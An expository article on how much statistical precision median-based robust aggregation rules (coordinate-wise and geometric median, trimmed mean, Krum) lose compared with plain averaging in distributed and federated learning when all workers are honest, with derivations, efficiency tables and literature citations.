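# The efficiency cost of median aggregation compared with averaging when no adversary is present

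## What do averaging and median aggregation compute, and what does efficiency mean?

Distributed learning trains one machine-learning model on many machines at once. Each machine, or worker, computes on its own share of the data and sends the result to a server, which combines the results into a single change to the model. Servers usually average the results, but an average gives any single faulty or hostile worker unlimited influence over the model. Since about 2017, researchers have therefore proposed using a median or a related rule instead. Even when every worker is honest, the combined result is typically less precise than the average would have been, and sometimes it settles on a different value altogether. Statisticians describe the loss of precision as a loss of efficiency.

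### One round of training

Training proceeds in rounds, and Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, describe a typical one. The server sends the current model, a vector x of d numbers, to all m workers. Each worker draws a small random batch of its examples and computes the gradient on that batch, meaning the direction in which the model's error rises fastest. It sends this gradient back as its update. The server then applies an aggregation rule A, a function that turns the m updates into one vector, and takes a step of size γ against the result:

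x_new = x_old − γ · A(x₁, …, xₘ)

where x₁, …, xₘ are the updates. In the classical method A is the plain average. The next round starts from the new model.

In federated learning, the workers are phones or institutions that don't share their data. The structure of a round stays the same, but each worker takes several gradient steps on its own data and then sends the resulting change to its model. The server aggregates these changes and adds the result to the old model, as in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (Chen, Zhang and Huang, 2025).

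Ruan and colleagues distinguish two reasons why honest workers send different vectors. The first is stochastic noise, which arises because each worker estimates the gradient on its full data from a small batch. The second is heterogeneous data. If one phone holds mostly photographs of dogs and another mostly screenshots, their gradients differ even without noise.

### Five aggregation rules

The mean adds the m updates and divides by m. For the coordinate-wise median, which Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018) analysed in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, the server sorts the m values of each vector entry separately and takes the middle one, or the midpoint of the two middle ones if m is even. The trimmed mean, also computed entry by entry, discards the f largest and the f smallest values and averages the remaining m − 2f, so f = 0 gives the mean and the largest possible f gives the median.

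The geometric median is the point z in d-dimensional space with the smallest sum of Euclidean distances to the updates, ‖x₁ − z‖ + … + ‖xₘ − z‖. *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui, 2019) uses a version with a weight on each distance. In one dimension the geometric median is the ordinary median, but in several dimensions it can be far from the coordinate-wise median. For example, if the updates are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), every coordinate has the values 0, 0 and 1, so the coordinate-wise median is (0, 0, 0) and the model would not move. The geometric median is (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) by symmetry, which here is also the mean.

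Krum, which Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, returns one of the updates unchanged instead of averaging them. For each update, the server finds the m − f − 2 closest other updates and adds up the squared distances to them. The update with the lowest total becomes the aggregate, and ties go to the worker with the smallest identifier. The rule's tolerance, f, is the number of bad workers it should withstand, and Krum requires 2f + 2 < m. *Approximate Agreement Algorithms for Byzantine Collaborative Learning* (Cambus, Melnyk and colleagues, 2025) defines Krum with plain distances instead of squared ones. A variant, MultiKrum, averages several of the updates with the lowest totals, and practitioners tend to prefer it to Krum, according to *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026).

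The mean, the geometric median and the coordinate-wise median are each the point z that minimises a total penalty on the differences xᵢ − z between the updates xᵢ and z, as Vlaski, Schroth and colleagues (2022) set out in *Robust and Efficient Aggregation for Distributed Learning*. The penalty is squared Euclidean distance for the mean, Euclidean distance for the geometric median, and the sum of absolute differences over the entries for the coordinate-wise median. The choice of penalty determines how much a distant update counts. For the mean, the differences sum to zero at the minimum, so an update twice as far away has twice the influence. For the geometric median, each update contributes a unit vector pointing from z towards it, so an update in a given direction has the same influence whether it is near or far.

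Averaging and the median can give very different results. Suppose seven workers report 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8 and 11 for a single entry, and then the last worker malfunctions and reports a million instead of 11.

| Rule | Seven honest values | 11 becomes 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 5 | 142,861 |
| Median | 4 | 4 |
| Trimmed mean, f = 1 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| Krum, f = 1 | 3 | 3 |

In Krum, the server scores each value by summing the squared distances to its four nearest neighbours. The value 3 has the lowest score. Its neighbours are 2, 4, 1 and 6, so its score is 1 + 1 + 4 + 9 = 15. The next lowest score is 18, for the value 4.

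### Why anyone leaves the mean

The right-hand column of the table shows the only argument against averaging. Blanchard and colleagues proved that one Byzantine worker, meaning a worker that may send anything, can force the average to equal any vector U by sending m·U minus the sum of the other updates. In the example, the six remaining values sum to 24, so a seventh worker that sends −59 changes the average from 5 to −5 and reverses the direction of the step. An attacker must know the other updates to do this, but a fault can ruin the average without that knowledge if it produces a large enough corrupted number. Yin and colleagues list crashes, faulty hardware, stalled computation and unreliable communication among the ordinary causes of such faults.

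As long as fewer than half the workers send bad values, the median stays between the smallest and largest honest values. It can still move within that range. If the workers that hold 1, 2 and 3 all send a million, the median rises from 4 to 11, and it would take a fourth bad worker to move it to a million. The geometric median has a similar guarantee, which Pillutla and colleagues take from the classical literature. If a share θ of the total weight is bad, with θ below one half, the geometric median's distance from any reference point is at most 2(1 − θ)/(1 − 2θ) times that of the farthest honest update. This factor is 3 when a quarter of the weight is bad and 11 at 45%, so robustness limits how far the geometric median can move but does not ensure that it stays close to the honest updates.

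No rule can tolerate the failure of half or more of the workers, since Bareilles and colleagues show that a bounded worst-case error requires m > 2f. The trimmed mean and Krum protect only against the number of failures that the server specifies in advance, whereas the two medians have no such setting. Chen and colleagues prove that setting this number too low can leave the error unbounded. An operator who does not know how many workers might fail therefore has a reason to set it high, but doing so reduces efficiency in every round, even when no worker fails.

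The median loses efficiency because the server cannot distinguish a faulty worker from an unusual but honest one. The 11 in the example might come from a broken machine, or from the only worker with a certain kind of data. The median is 4 either way, because it ignores how far the 11 lies from the other values. Yin and colleagues give the extreme case of a server that always outputs zero, which is perfectly immune to Byzantine workers but learns nothing.

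### Efficiency, counted in workers

If the same round were repeated many times from the same model, with fresh random batches each time, the aggregate would differ slightly on each repetition. Its variance is the average squared deviation from its long-run average. If the m updates are independent and each has variance σ² in a given coordinate, their sum has variance mσ² in that coordinate. Dividing the sum by m to get the mean divides the variance by m², which leaves σ²/m.

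Relative efficiency compares another rule with this benchmark:

e = (variance of the mean) / (variance of the other rule)

for the same number of workers and with both rules estimating the same value. If the other rule's variance also falls in proportion to 1/m, it equals σ²/(e·m), and the rule needs m/e workers to be as precise as a mean of m. Take e = 0.64, which is roughly the median's efficiency for a large number of Gaussian updates (the exact limit is 2/π). A median of 100 workers is then about as precise as a mean of 64, and matching a mean of 100 takes about 157. An operator who cannot recruit more workers has to get the precision elsewhere, for example from larger batches, or accept a variance about 57% higher.

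Efficiency depends on both the aggregation rule and the noise distribution. When the noise has heavy tails, so that honest updates are occasionally extreme, e can exceed 1, which means the median is more precise than the average.

Vlaski and colleagues write that rules based on medians and trimmed means require significantly higher participation than averaging to reach the same performance when no worker misbehaves. They report that this loss is known in the literature and "generally accepted as a necessary price to pay" for robustness. They reject that view and propose a rule meant to be both robust and efficient. NIPS reviewers raised a similar concern as early as 2017 about *Machine Learning with Adversaries*, the conference version of the Krum paper. One objected that without Byzantine failures the method "lags far behind simple averaging", and another asked how large the loss could become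 and whether anything bounds it. As late as 2025, Yang, Shi and Li, in *On the Tension between Byzantine Robustness and No-Attack Accuracy in Distributed Learning*, knew of almost no theoretical work on how robust rules behave when there are no Byzantine workers, although such runs occur in practice.

### Variance and bias

An operator can in principle make up for the median's lower efficiency by adding workers. But relative efficiency assumes that both rules estimate the same value, and the median and the mean may estimate different values.

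Write θ for the true average update in one coordinate, that is, the average over all workers with the batch noise removed, and E[A] for the long-run average of the aggregate. The error A − θ is the sum of A − E[A] and E[A] − θ. Squaring this sum and averaging over repetitions gives

E[(A − θ)²] = Var(A) + (E[A] − θ)²

because the cross term averages to zero. For a whole update vector, the same identity holds after summing over the d coordinates. With honest workers and unbiased gradients the second term is zero for the mean. For a median it may not be. Some of the gap can fade as more workers join, and bias here means the part that remains however many there are.

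The seven values from the example can illustrate either kind of error. If they are readings of one common quantity with symmetric noise, the mean and the median estimate the same thing, and the difference between 5 and 4 is due to chance and would tend to shrink with more workers. If the workers instead hold different data and each value is that worker's exact gradient, the true average is 5 and the median is wrong by 1, an error that would remain with 700 workers in the same proportions.

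Adding workers therefore reduces the variance but not the bias. Suppose σ² = 1 and the median has an efficiency of 0.64 and a bias of 0.1. With 100 workers, the mean has an expected squared error of 0.01, while the median has 0.0156 from variance and 0.01 from squared bias, about two and a half times as much in total. With 10,000 workers, the mean's error falls to 0.0001, while the median's stays slightly above 0.01, about a hundred times as large and nearly all due to bias.

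A median can do worse than averaging on both counts even when all the workers draw their data from the same source. For m workers with n examples each and no Byzantine workers, Yin and colleagues bound the error of median-based training by a term of order 1/√(nm), the usual rate for averaging, plus a term of order 1/n. The second term does not shrink as workers are added, and it is the larger one when there are more workers than examples per worker. This is only an upper bound, so it does not prove that the extra error occurs. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi give stronger evidence in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (2020). They show that median-type rules can fail to converge in realistic cases, even with identically distributed data and no Byzantine workers.

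## How much precision does a median lose in one dimension?

The median's efficiency of about 0.64 applies only to Gaussian noise and many workers. Uniform noise lowers it to about 0.33, and heavy-tailed noise can raise it without limit. Efficiency varies because the mean's variance depends on the updates' overall spread, while the median's depends on their density near the centre.

To see this, take a single entry of the update vector and suppose that the m honest values are independent draws from one probability density p, symmetric about θ. Symmetry gives the noise the same mean and median, so the two rules differ only in variance. (Skewed noise adds a bias, which is a separate problem.)

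### The large-sample variance

Finding a median is a matter of counting. Let K be the number of values below θ. Each value falls below θ with probability ½, like a coin toss, so K has mean m/2 and variance m/4. If K equals m/2, the median is close to θ. If K falls short of m/2 by five, the median lies about five values further up. An interval of small length h near θ contains about m·p(θ)·h values, so neighbouring values there are on average 1/(m·p(θ)) apart. The median's error is therefore roughly the shortfall multiplied by this spacing:

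median − θ ≈ (m/2 − K) / (m·p(θ))

Only K is random on the right-hand side, and its variance is m/4, so

Var(median) ≈ (m/4) / (m²·p(θ)²) = 1 / (4m·p(θ)²)

The derivation treats the density as constant over the distance that the median moves. That distance shrinks in proportion to 1/√m, so the approximation improves as workers join. The textbook *The Probability Lifesaver* states the same result as the Median Theorem, and requires the density to be nonzero at the median and continuously differentiable nearby. Under the theorem, the median's distribution approaches a normal curve with this variance, but that alone does not guarantee that the median's actual variance approaches the same value. Chu and Hotelling proved that, under certain regularity conditions, the median's central moments, including the variance, also converge to those of the normal curve.

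Without the condition on the density, adding workers may not make the median more precise. Suppose each update is equally likely to lie near −1 or +1, with nothing in between. The median then usually lands in whichever cluster is larger, and its variance stays close to 1 however many workers take part.

Dividing the mean's variance, σ²/m, by the median's gives the large-sample efficiency:

e = 4·p(θ)²·σ²

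Only the shape of the noise distribution matters. The number of workers cancels out, and so does the scale of the noise, since doubling the spread halves p(θ) and doubles σ.

A Gaussian density has height 1/(σ√(2π)) at its centre. Substituting this gives the median a variance of πσ²/(2m) and an efficiency of 2/π ≈ 0.637 relative to the mean. Matching the mean's precision therefore takes π/2 ≈ 1.57 times as many workers. With the same number of workers, the median's standard error is √(π/2) ≈ 1.25 times the mean's. *The Asymptotics of Wide Remedians* (2024) says the median "squanders" about 36.3% of its data.

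Pierre-Simon Laplace derived the large-sample distributions of the mean and the median in the early nineteenth century, and Ronald Fisher introduced the term "efficiency" for comparing the precision of estimators in 1922.

### Small numbers of workers

Many distributed systems have fewer than ten workers, too few for a large-sample formula to be reliable. Exact values for Gaussian noise have been available since the mid-twentieth century. The variances below, for noise with σ² = 1, come from Mary Natrella's table in the National Bureau of Standards' *Miscellaneous Studies in Probability and Statistics* (1964). The efficiency is 1/m divided by the variance.

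| Workers | Variance of the median | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.500 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.449 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 0.298 | 0.84 |
| 5 | 0.287 | 0.70 |
| 6 | 0.215 | 0.78 |
| 7 | 0.210 | 0.68 |
| 8 | 0.168 | 0.74 |
| 9 | 0.166 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.138 | 0.72 |

At every size in the table, the median loses less precision than the limit of 2/π suggests. With one or two workers the median and the mean are the same number, so the efficiency starts at 1 and then declines. For three workers the median's exact variance is 1 − √3/π. Eisenhart, Deming and Martin (1963) continue the series for odd numbers up to 95 in the National Bureau of Standards' *Tables Describing Small-Sample Properties of the Mean, Median, Standard Deviation*. Squaring and inverting their ratios of standard deviations gives efficiencies of 0.66 at 15 workers, 0.65 at 25 and 0.64 at 95, so the limit is a good approximation from a few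 dozen workers on.

The median is more precise with an even number of workers because the server then averages the two middle values, and their errors partly cancel. With an odd number, the output is a single worker's value. Going from three workers to four cuts the median's variance by a third. Going from four to five cuts it by only 4%, although the mean's variance falls by 20%. A fifth worker therefore adds almost no precision under the median, but it raises the number of Byzantine workers the median can withstand from one to two, which may be the better reason to add it.

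Natrella also computed the precision when a server with an odd number of workers skips the middle value and averages its two neighbours. With five workers, the average of the second and fourth values has a variance of 0.231, an efficiency of 0.87 compared with 0.70 for the median. One bad worker cannot move this average outside the range of the honest values, but two could. With three workers, the neighbours are the smallest and largest values, and their average has an efficiency of 0.92 but offers no protection against a bad worker. Under Gaussian noise, the values on either side of the median therefore contain much of the information that it loses.

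### Noise that is not Gaussian

The efficiency e = 4·p(θ)²·σ² depends on the density's height at the centre and its variance. For noise that is uniform on an interval of width w, the height is 1/w and the variance is w²/12, so e = 4/12 = 1/3. No symmetric distribution with a single peak at its centre has a lower e, because the uniform has the smallest variance for a given central height.

The median is more precise than the mean under Laplace noise, which has a sharp peak and exponential tails. The density is e^(−|x−θ|/b)/(2b), with height 1/(2b) at the centre and variance 2b², so e = 4 · 1/(4b²) · 2b² = 2. The mean needs twice as many workers as the median to match its precision.

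These limits also take many workers to reach. The uniform and Gaussian values in the following table come from Natrella's variances, and the Laplace values come from integrating the exact density of the median.

| Noise | 3 workers | 5 workers | Many workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| Gaussian | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Laplace | 1.04 | 1.14 | 2.00 |

The median's advantage under Laplace noise is barely noticeable in a small system. Eisenhart and colleagues found that with three workers, the mean gives slightly narrower confidence limits than the median at the 95%, 98% and 99% levels, despite its larger variance. With five workers, it still does so at 98% and 99%. Under uniform noise with σ² = 1, Natrella's variance for the median rises from 0.400 with four workers to 0.429 with five, so adding an honest worker makes the aggregate less precise.

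Student's t distribution covers the range between Gaussian and very heavy-tailed noise. Its parameter ν, the degrees of freedom, sets how quickly the tails fall off, and the distribution approaches a Gaussian as ν grows. For ν > 2 the efficiency formula becomes

e = 4 / (π(ν − 2)) · [Γ((ν + 1)/2) / Γ(ν/2)]²

where Γ is the gamma function. This gives 0.76 at ten degrees of freedom, 0.96 at five, 1.125 at four and 1.62 at three. The median therefore overtakes the mean between four and five degrees of freedom, where the noise still has a finite variance and would not strike most people as wild. At two degrees of freedom or fewer the variance is infinite, and the mean's disadvantage has no limit.

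At one degree of freedom the distribution is called the Cauchy, and the mean of a thousand Cauchy values is exactly as spread out as a single value. In the 1964 National Bureau of Standards volume, Cyrus Derman found that the mean becomes as good as the median once everything beyond 3.41 units from the centre is cut off, about 9% of the values on each side. Extreme values make the mean imprecise on heavy-tailed data, and removing them solves the problem, but here that requires discarding nearly a fifth of the data.

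### A few noisy values among many ordinary ones

Noise can also be Gaussian for most workers and much wider for a few. The statistician John Tukey studied this case with the contaminated normal model. Each value has probability 1 − δ of coming from a Gaussian with standard deviation 1, and probability δ of coming from a Gaussian with the same centre and standard deviation k. In distributed training, the wide component could represent honest workers that draw an unusual batch, in which case no worker is faulty and every value is unbiased.

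The variance of a value is 1 + δ(k² − 1), and the density at the centre is (1 − δ + δ/k)/√(2π). The efficiency is therefore

e = (2/π) · (1 + δ(k² − 1)) · (1 − δ + δ/k)²

If k = 3 and δ = 0.1, one value in ten has three times the usual spread. The variance rises to 1.8, with half of it coming from those wider values, while the central density falls by only 7%. This gives e = 0.998, so the two rules are practically tied. With ten times the spread, they tie at about δ = 0.006, or six values in a thousand. Contamination this small could easily go unnoticed in a histogram of a few hundred updates, yet it cancels the whole advantage that the mean has under pure Gaussian noise.

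If the noise is exactly Gaussian, the median needs 57% more workers than the mean to reach the same precision. If 40% of the values have ten times the spread of the rest, the mean needs more than ten times as many workers as the median. An operator who knows nothing about the noise might therefore reasonably prefer the median for its precision alone, even with no attackers.

### When each worker sends an average

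That argument applies to the distribution of the values the server receives, and in machine learning each value is usually already an average. A worker computes the gradients of n examples and sends their mean. By the central limit theorem, this mean is close to Gaussian when n is large, as long as the gradient of a single example has finite variance. The server's median is then a median of means, and its efficiency returns to about 2/π regardless of how the noise in individual examples is distributed.

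With Laplace noise, the large-sample efficiency of the median is 2 if each worker sends the gradient of one example. With two examples per worker it falls to exactly 1, so the median has no advantage over averaging. It is 0.78 with four examples, 0.70 with eight and about 0.65 with 32. With uniform noise, the efficiency approaches the limit of 2/π from below, rising from 0.33 with one example to 0.59 with four. For symmetric noise and a large number n of examples per worker, the efficiency is approximately (2/π)(1 + κ/(4n)). Here κ is the excess kurtosis of a single example, which measures how heavy the tails are and equals 0 for a Gaussian and 3 for the Laplace distribution.

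Minsker (2022), in *U-statistics of growing order and sub-Gaussian mean estimators with sharp constants*, states the general result. Let σ² now be the variance of a single example and N = mn the total number of examples. If σ² is finite, the error of the median of means, multiplied by √N, approaches a Gaussian with variance (π/2)σ². For the mean of all N examples, the corresponding variance is σ². *Robust and efficient mean estimation* (2020) cites the (π/2)σ² variance when it notes that the median of means is robust and needs no tuning but is not asymptotically efficient.

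The result requires the number of blocks, here the number of workers m, to grow slowly enough for the bias to become negligible. If the data have a finite third moment, it is enough for m to grow more slowly than √N, or equivalently, for m to become small relative to n. The upper bound of Yin and colleagues has a similar threshold, since its extra term of order 1/n dominates once there are more workers than examples per worker. The factor π/2 therefore describes the whole loss of precision when a few workers have large batches, but may not when many phones have a handful of examples each.

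With Laplace-distributed examples, the median of all N individual values would have half the variance of the mean, while the median of the workers' averages has π/2 times the variance of the mean. The median of averages therefore needs about three times as much data for the same precision. However, computing the median over individual examples would require workers to send every example's gradient separately, which multiplies the communication by n.

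Minsker also shows that the chance of the median of means missing by more than σ√(t/N) is at most about 2·exp(−t/π) over a wide range of t. For the mean of Gaussian data the bound is 2·exp(−t/2), and no estimator can improve on it. Equal confidence therefore requires t to be π/2 times as large, which makes the interval 25% wider, the same ratio as for the standard error. On heavy-tailed data, however, the mean satisfies such a bound only over a much narrower range of t. The median of means gives up some precision in a typical round in exchange for fewer very bad rounds. Minsker's main contribution is a modified version that reduces the limiting variance to σ².

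The central limit effect also lowers the median's efficiency when servers are arranged in layers. Suppose that regional servers each take the median of their own workers' values, and a central server takes the median of the results. Each regional median is nearly Gaussian if its group is large, so taking their median multiplies the efficiency by another factor of 2/π. *The Asymptotics of Wide Remedians* proves this for the remedian, a median of medians repeated over k layers, whose efficiency is (2/π)^(k−1) times that of a single median of all the values. With Gaussian noise, two layers have 41% of the mean's efficiency and three layers have 26%.

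### Is real gradient noise Gaussian?

The central limit theorem needs finite variance. If gradient noise had infinite variance, a worker's batch average would keep its heavy tails at any batch size, and the median could retain its advantage. Recent work on training algorithms often allows for this. For instance, *Tight Complexity of Muon under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (Zhang and Lin, 2026) analyses Muon, a method for updating a network's weight matrices, assuming that the noise has a finite moment of some order α between 1 and 2 but not that its variance is finite.

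Whether infinite variance can occur in a training run depends on the source of the randomness. *On the Convergence of Vanilla Adam under Heavy-Tailed Noise and Index Sampling* (2026) distinguishes between the population the data came from and the uniform sampling of examples from the resulting fixed dataset. Gradients can have infinite variance over the population, but a fixed dataset contains finitely many examples, so if each has a finite gradient at the current model, the gradient of a randomly chosen example has finite variance. The central limit theorem then applies in principle, although a few extreme examples may dominate the variance so strongly that no practical batch is large enough for the normal approximation to be accurate.

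Measurements of noise in language models mostly find tails heavier than Gaussian. *Robust Langevin Sampling under State-Dependent Heavy-Tailed Noise* (Sahin, Kaya and colleagues, 2026) reports such noise in fine-tuning large language models with LoRA, a technique that trains a small number of added parameters. It also lists earlier reports of heavy tails in training the language model BERT and the image-text model CLIP, and in fine-tuning the BERT variants ALBERT and RoBERTa.

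Sahin and colleagues use a median to address the problem in a setting without attackers. Their algorithm evaluates the gradient three times on independent random draws, takes the geometric median as a centre, and adds a fourth evaluation after limiting its distance from that centre. In one dimension, if a single evaluation misses by more than t with probability of order t^(−α), the median of three misses by that much only when at least two evaluations do, which has probability of order t^(−2α). The median of three therefore has finite variance for any α above 1, even when a single evaluation, and hence the mean of three, does not.

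Researchers often measure how heavy the tails are with a single number, the tail index, which they estimate from sampled gradients. An index of 2 corresponds to Gaussian noise, and lower values mean heavier tails and infinite variance.

If the noise had an index of 1.2, for example, the typical error of a mean of m values would fall only in proportion to m^(−1/6), compared with m^(−1/2) for the median. With 100 workers, averaging would cut the error by a factor of about two, and the median by about ten. But an estimated index is weak evidence for infinite variance, because estimators of this kind generally assume that the noise follows a particular family of heavy-tailed laws. Noise with finite variance and occasional large values, such as Tukey's mixture, can also produce a low estimate.

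Yu, Tao and colleagues (2026) examined the distribution more directly in *Sign-Based Optimizers Are Effective Under Heavy-Tailed Noise*. They trained nanoGPT, a small language model, on the web-text dataset C4 and recorded how the gradient varied between mini-batches at randomly chosen coordinates. When they plotted the values against Gaussian quantiles, the points departed from the straight line that Gaussian noise would follow. These gradients were already averaged over mini-batches, so batch averaging had not made the noise Gaussian at those coordinates. The plots cover only a sample of coordinates in a model at initialisation, so they do not show how common such coordinates are later in training. They also found that the noise grows in proportion to the gradient, which affects the errors of both the median and the mean but not the ratio between them.

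They connect heavy tails in language modelling with Zipf's law, which says that a few words are very common and most are rare, and they write that gradient noise in computer vision is typically more concentrated. For image models trained with sizeable batches, 2/π is thus a sensible first estimate of the median's efficiency. For language models, the median may lose less precision at some coordinates, or even gain some. But the rare words that produce heavy tails can also skew the updates, and the median then generally estimates a value other than the mean, so greater precision may not make it more accurate.

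The median's efficiency relative to the mean depends on p(θ) and σ, and neither a tail index nor a quantile plot gives its value. An operator can measure it without estimating p(θ) or σ. With the model held fixed, the operator collects a few thousand honest updates, repeatedly draws m of them at random, and compares the variance of the means with the variance of the medians in each coordinate.

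## Does the geometric median pay the same price in many dimensions?

The coordinate-wise median has the same efficiency in any number of dimensions, because the server treats each entry of the updates separately. The geometric median treats each update as a whole vector, and for Gaussian noise with equal variance in every coordinate, its efficiency rises from 0.64 in one dimension to 0.95 in ten and 0.995 in a hundred. With no adversary, it therefore loses almost no precision in high dimensions. This result depends on the noise having similar strength in many directions, but in neural networks a few directions often account for much of the noise.

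### A weighted average

At the geometric median z, the unit vectors pointing from z to the updates add up to zero. Each of them equals (xᵢ − z)/‖xᵢ − z‖, and solving for z gives

z = (w₁x₁ + … + wₘxₘ) / (w₁ + … + wₘ), with wᵢ = 1/‖xᵢ − z‖

The geometric median is therefore an average in which each update has a weight inversely proportional to its distance from z. Since the weights depend on z, the server has to find z iteratively. The Weiszfeld iteration starts from a guess such as the mean, computes the weights from the distances to that guess, and takes the weighted average as the next guess. For the seven values 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8 and 11, it starts at the mean, 5, moves to 4.72, 4.46 and 4.25, and eventually converges to the median, 4.

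An update that coincides with the current guess would have infinite weight. Pillutla and colleagues' smoothed version avoids this by replacing any distance below a small ε with ε. *FedSECA* (2024), which proposes a different Byzantine-tolerant rule, runs their method for three iterations in its comparisons. In the one-dimensional example, three iterations starting from the mean would get three quarters of the way to the median.

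The distances of the updates from the true value θ vary widely in one dimension but, relative to their size, very little in many dimensions. The squared distance is the sum of d squared noise terms. If these terms are independent and Gaussian with variance σ², the sum has mean dσ² and standard deviation σ²√(2d). The distance is therefore about σ√d, with a relative spread of about 1/√(2d), which is 22% for ten dimensions, 0.7% for ten thousand and 0.07% for a million. The weights vary by the same percentages, so the geometric median is close to the plain average.

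In many dimensions, the geometric median lies close to the mean even with a handful of workers. Their updates are nearly the same distance from one another, about σ√(2d), like the corners of an equilateral triangle or a regular tetrahedron. If the distances were exactly equal, the geometric median and the mean would coincide.

### Efficiency under equal-variance noise

For a large number of workers, the efficiency follows from the condition that the unit vectors add up to zero. Let rᵢ be the distance from θ to update i, and uᵢ the unit vector in that direction. If z differs from θ by a small vector δ, the unit vector from z to the update differs from uᵢ by about −(1/rᵢ)(δ − (uᵢ·δ)uᵢ), since only the part of δ perpendicular to uᵢ changes the direction. The condition becomes

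Σ uᵢ ≈ Σ (1/rᵢ)(δ − (uᵢ·δ)uᵢ)

Suppose the noise is spherically symmetric, meaning that it has the same distribution in every direction. Then uᵢ is independent of rᵢ, the term (uᵢ·δ)uᵢ averages δ/d, and the right-hand side is about m·E[1/r]·(1 − 1/d)·δ. The squared entries of a unit vector sum to 1, so each entry of uᵢ has variance 1/d, and each entry of the sum has variance m/d. In each coordinate, the geometric median therefore has a variance of about

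d / (m·(d − 1)²·(E[1/r])²)

*The quarter median* (2022) states the same formula. The mean has variance σ²/m, and σ² equals E[r²]/d, so the efficiency is

e = (1 − 1/d)² · E[r²] · (E[1/r])²

For Gaussian noise, E[r²] = dσ² and E[1/r] = Γ((d−1)/2) / (√2·σ·Γ(d/2)), which gives

e = ((d−1)²/(2d)) · [Γ((d−1)/2) / Γ(d/2)]²

| Dimension | Efficiency of the geometric median | Workers needed to match a mean of 100 |
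|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.785 | 127 |
| 3 | 0.849 | 118 |
| 10 | 0.951 | 105 |
| 100 | 0.995 | 101 |

The coordinate-wise median needs 157 workers in every row. For large d, the geometric median's loss is about 1/(2d). This agrees with the spread of the weights, because weights with a relative spread of 1/√(2d) raise the variance of an average by a fraction equal to the square of that spread, or 1/(2d).

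The geometric median's advantage over the coordinate-wise median extends beyond Gaussian noise. Dhar and Chaudhuri derive the large-sample variance of both in *On Asymptotic Efficiency and Robustness of Multivariate Medians*. For spherically symmetric noise, the ratio of the geometric median's variance to the coordinate-wise median's depends only on the dimension. It is 1 for d = 1 and 0.81 for d = 2, and each increase of d by two multiplies it by d(d + 2)/(d + 1)², which is less than 1. The ratio approaches 2/π, so in high dimensions the coordinate-wise median needs about 57% more workers than the geometric median for the same variance, whatever the shape of the tails.

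Majumdar and Chatterjee (2019), in *On Weighted Multivariate Sign Functions*, attribute the low efficiency of methods based on unit vectors to their discarding of magnitudes. When all updates are about equally far from the centre, the magnitudes contain almost no information, so discarding them barely reduces efficiency.

The formula applies when there are many workers and the dimension is fixed, but real models have far more parameters than workers. Statisticians have also studied the case where the dimension grows with the sample. *The Asymptotic Properties of the One-Sample Spatial Rank Methods* (Möttönen, Oja and colleagues, 2023) lists several such results, and *High-Dimensional Data Analysis for Elliptically Symmetric Distributions* (Feng, 2026) covers them at book length. Most of the results assume elliptical symmetry, which allows different variances in different directions but no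 skew.

### When a few directions carry most of the variance

Magyar shows in *The efficiencies of the spatial median and spatial sign covariance matrix* that, under elliptical symmetry, the geometric median is most efficient relative to the best available estimator when the noise has the same spread in all directions.

The noise's covariance matrix Σ determines how far a case is from this ideal. Its eigenvalues are the variances along d perpendicular directions, and their sum, the trace tr(Σ), is the total variance. Dividing the trace by the largest eigenvalue, ‖Σ‖, gives the effective rank, which equals d when all directions have the same variance and 1 when all the variance is in one direction.

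Möttönen and colleagues give the large-sample covariance of the geometric median, under mild conditions on the noise distribution, as A⁻¹BA⁻¹/m, where A is the average of (I − uuᵀ)/r and B is the average of uuᵀ. The following table shows the efficiency calculated from this formula for Gaussian noise in which one direction has a given share of the total variance and very many other directions share the rest equally. Efficiency here compares variances summed over all coordinates.

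| Share of the leading direction | Effective rank | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 1.00 |
| 50% | 2 | 0.94 |
| 90% | 1.1 | 0.80 |
| 99% | 1.01 | 0.70 |
| 100% | 1 | 0.64 |

The geometric median loses little efficiency relative to the mean, even when much of the variance is concentrated. With half the variance in one direction, the loss is only 6%, and when the effective rank r is large, the loss is at most about 1/(2r).

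*The spatial distribution in infinite dimensional spaces and related quantiles and depths* (2014) reports similar values for random curves, which are vectors with infinitely many dimensions. For Brownian motion, a jagged random path whose leading direction has 81.1% of the variance, the efficiency is 0.83. For fractional Brownian motion, where a parameter H controls how smooth the path is, the efficiency falls from 0.923 at H = 0.1 to 0.718 at H = 0.9. At H = 1 the path would be a straight line with a random slope, so it would vary in only one direction and the efficiency would be 2/π.

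Correlation between coordinates can produce a dominant direction even if all coordinates have equal variance. If every pair of coordinates has a correlation of 0.5, the direction in which they all move together accounts for half the total variance, whether there are a thousand coordinates or a million, so the effective rank is about 2. Extra dimensions increase the geometric median's efficiency only if they add independent noise.

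The geometric median can also lose more efficiency in the weaker directions than its total variance indicates. When one direction dominates, an update's distance from z depends mostly on its noise in that direction. The few updates near the centre along it receive most of the weight, so in all other directions the aggregate is an average of only a few workers. If the leading direction has 99% of the variance, the geometric median's variance is 1.4 times the mean's along that direction and 1.9 times the mean's in the others. *The quarter median* gives the threshold for two dimensions. Once the variance along the shorter axis is below 3.8% of that along the longer one, the geometric median's variance on the shorter axis exceeds π/2 times the mean's, which makes it worse than the coordinate-wise median on that axis.

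The geometric median also depends on the units of the coordinates. Rotating all updates rotates the result in the same way, but Möttönen and colleagues point out that rescaling individual coordinates may not rescale the result to match. If one layer's gradients become ten times as large, that layer has more influence on the distances, and the aggregate changes in every other layer too. With the coordinate-wise median, rescaling one layer does not affect the others.

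### When some updates are noisier than others

In the formula for spherically symmetric noise, the product E[r²]·(E[1/r])² is at least 1. It equals 1 when all distances are equal and grows without limit as they become more variable. Under such noise in a thousand dimensions, the geometric median is therefore at most 0.2% less precise than the mean, and it is more precise than the mean if the distances have heavy tails.

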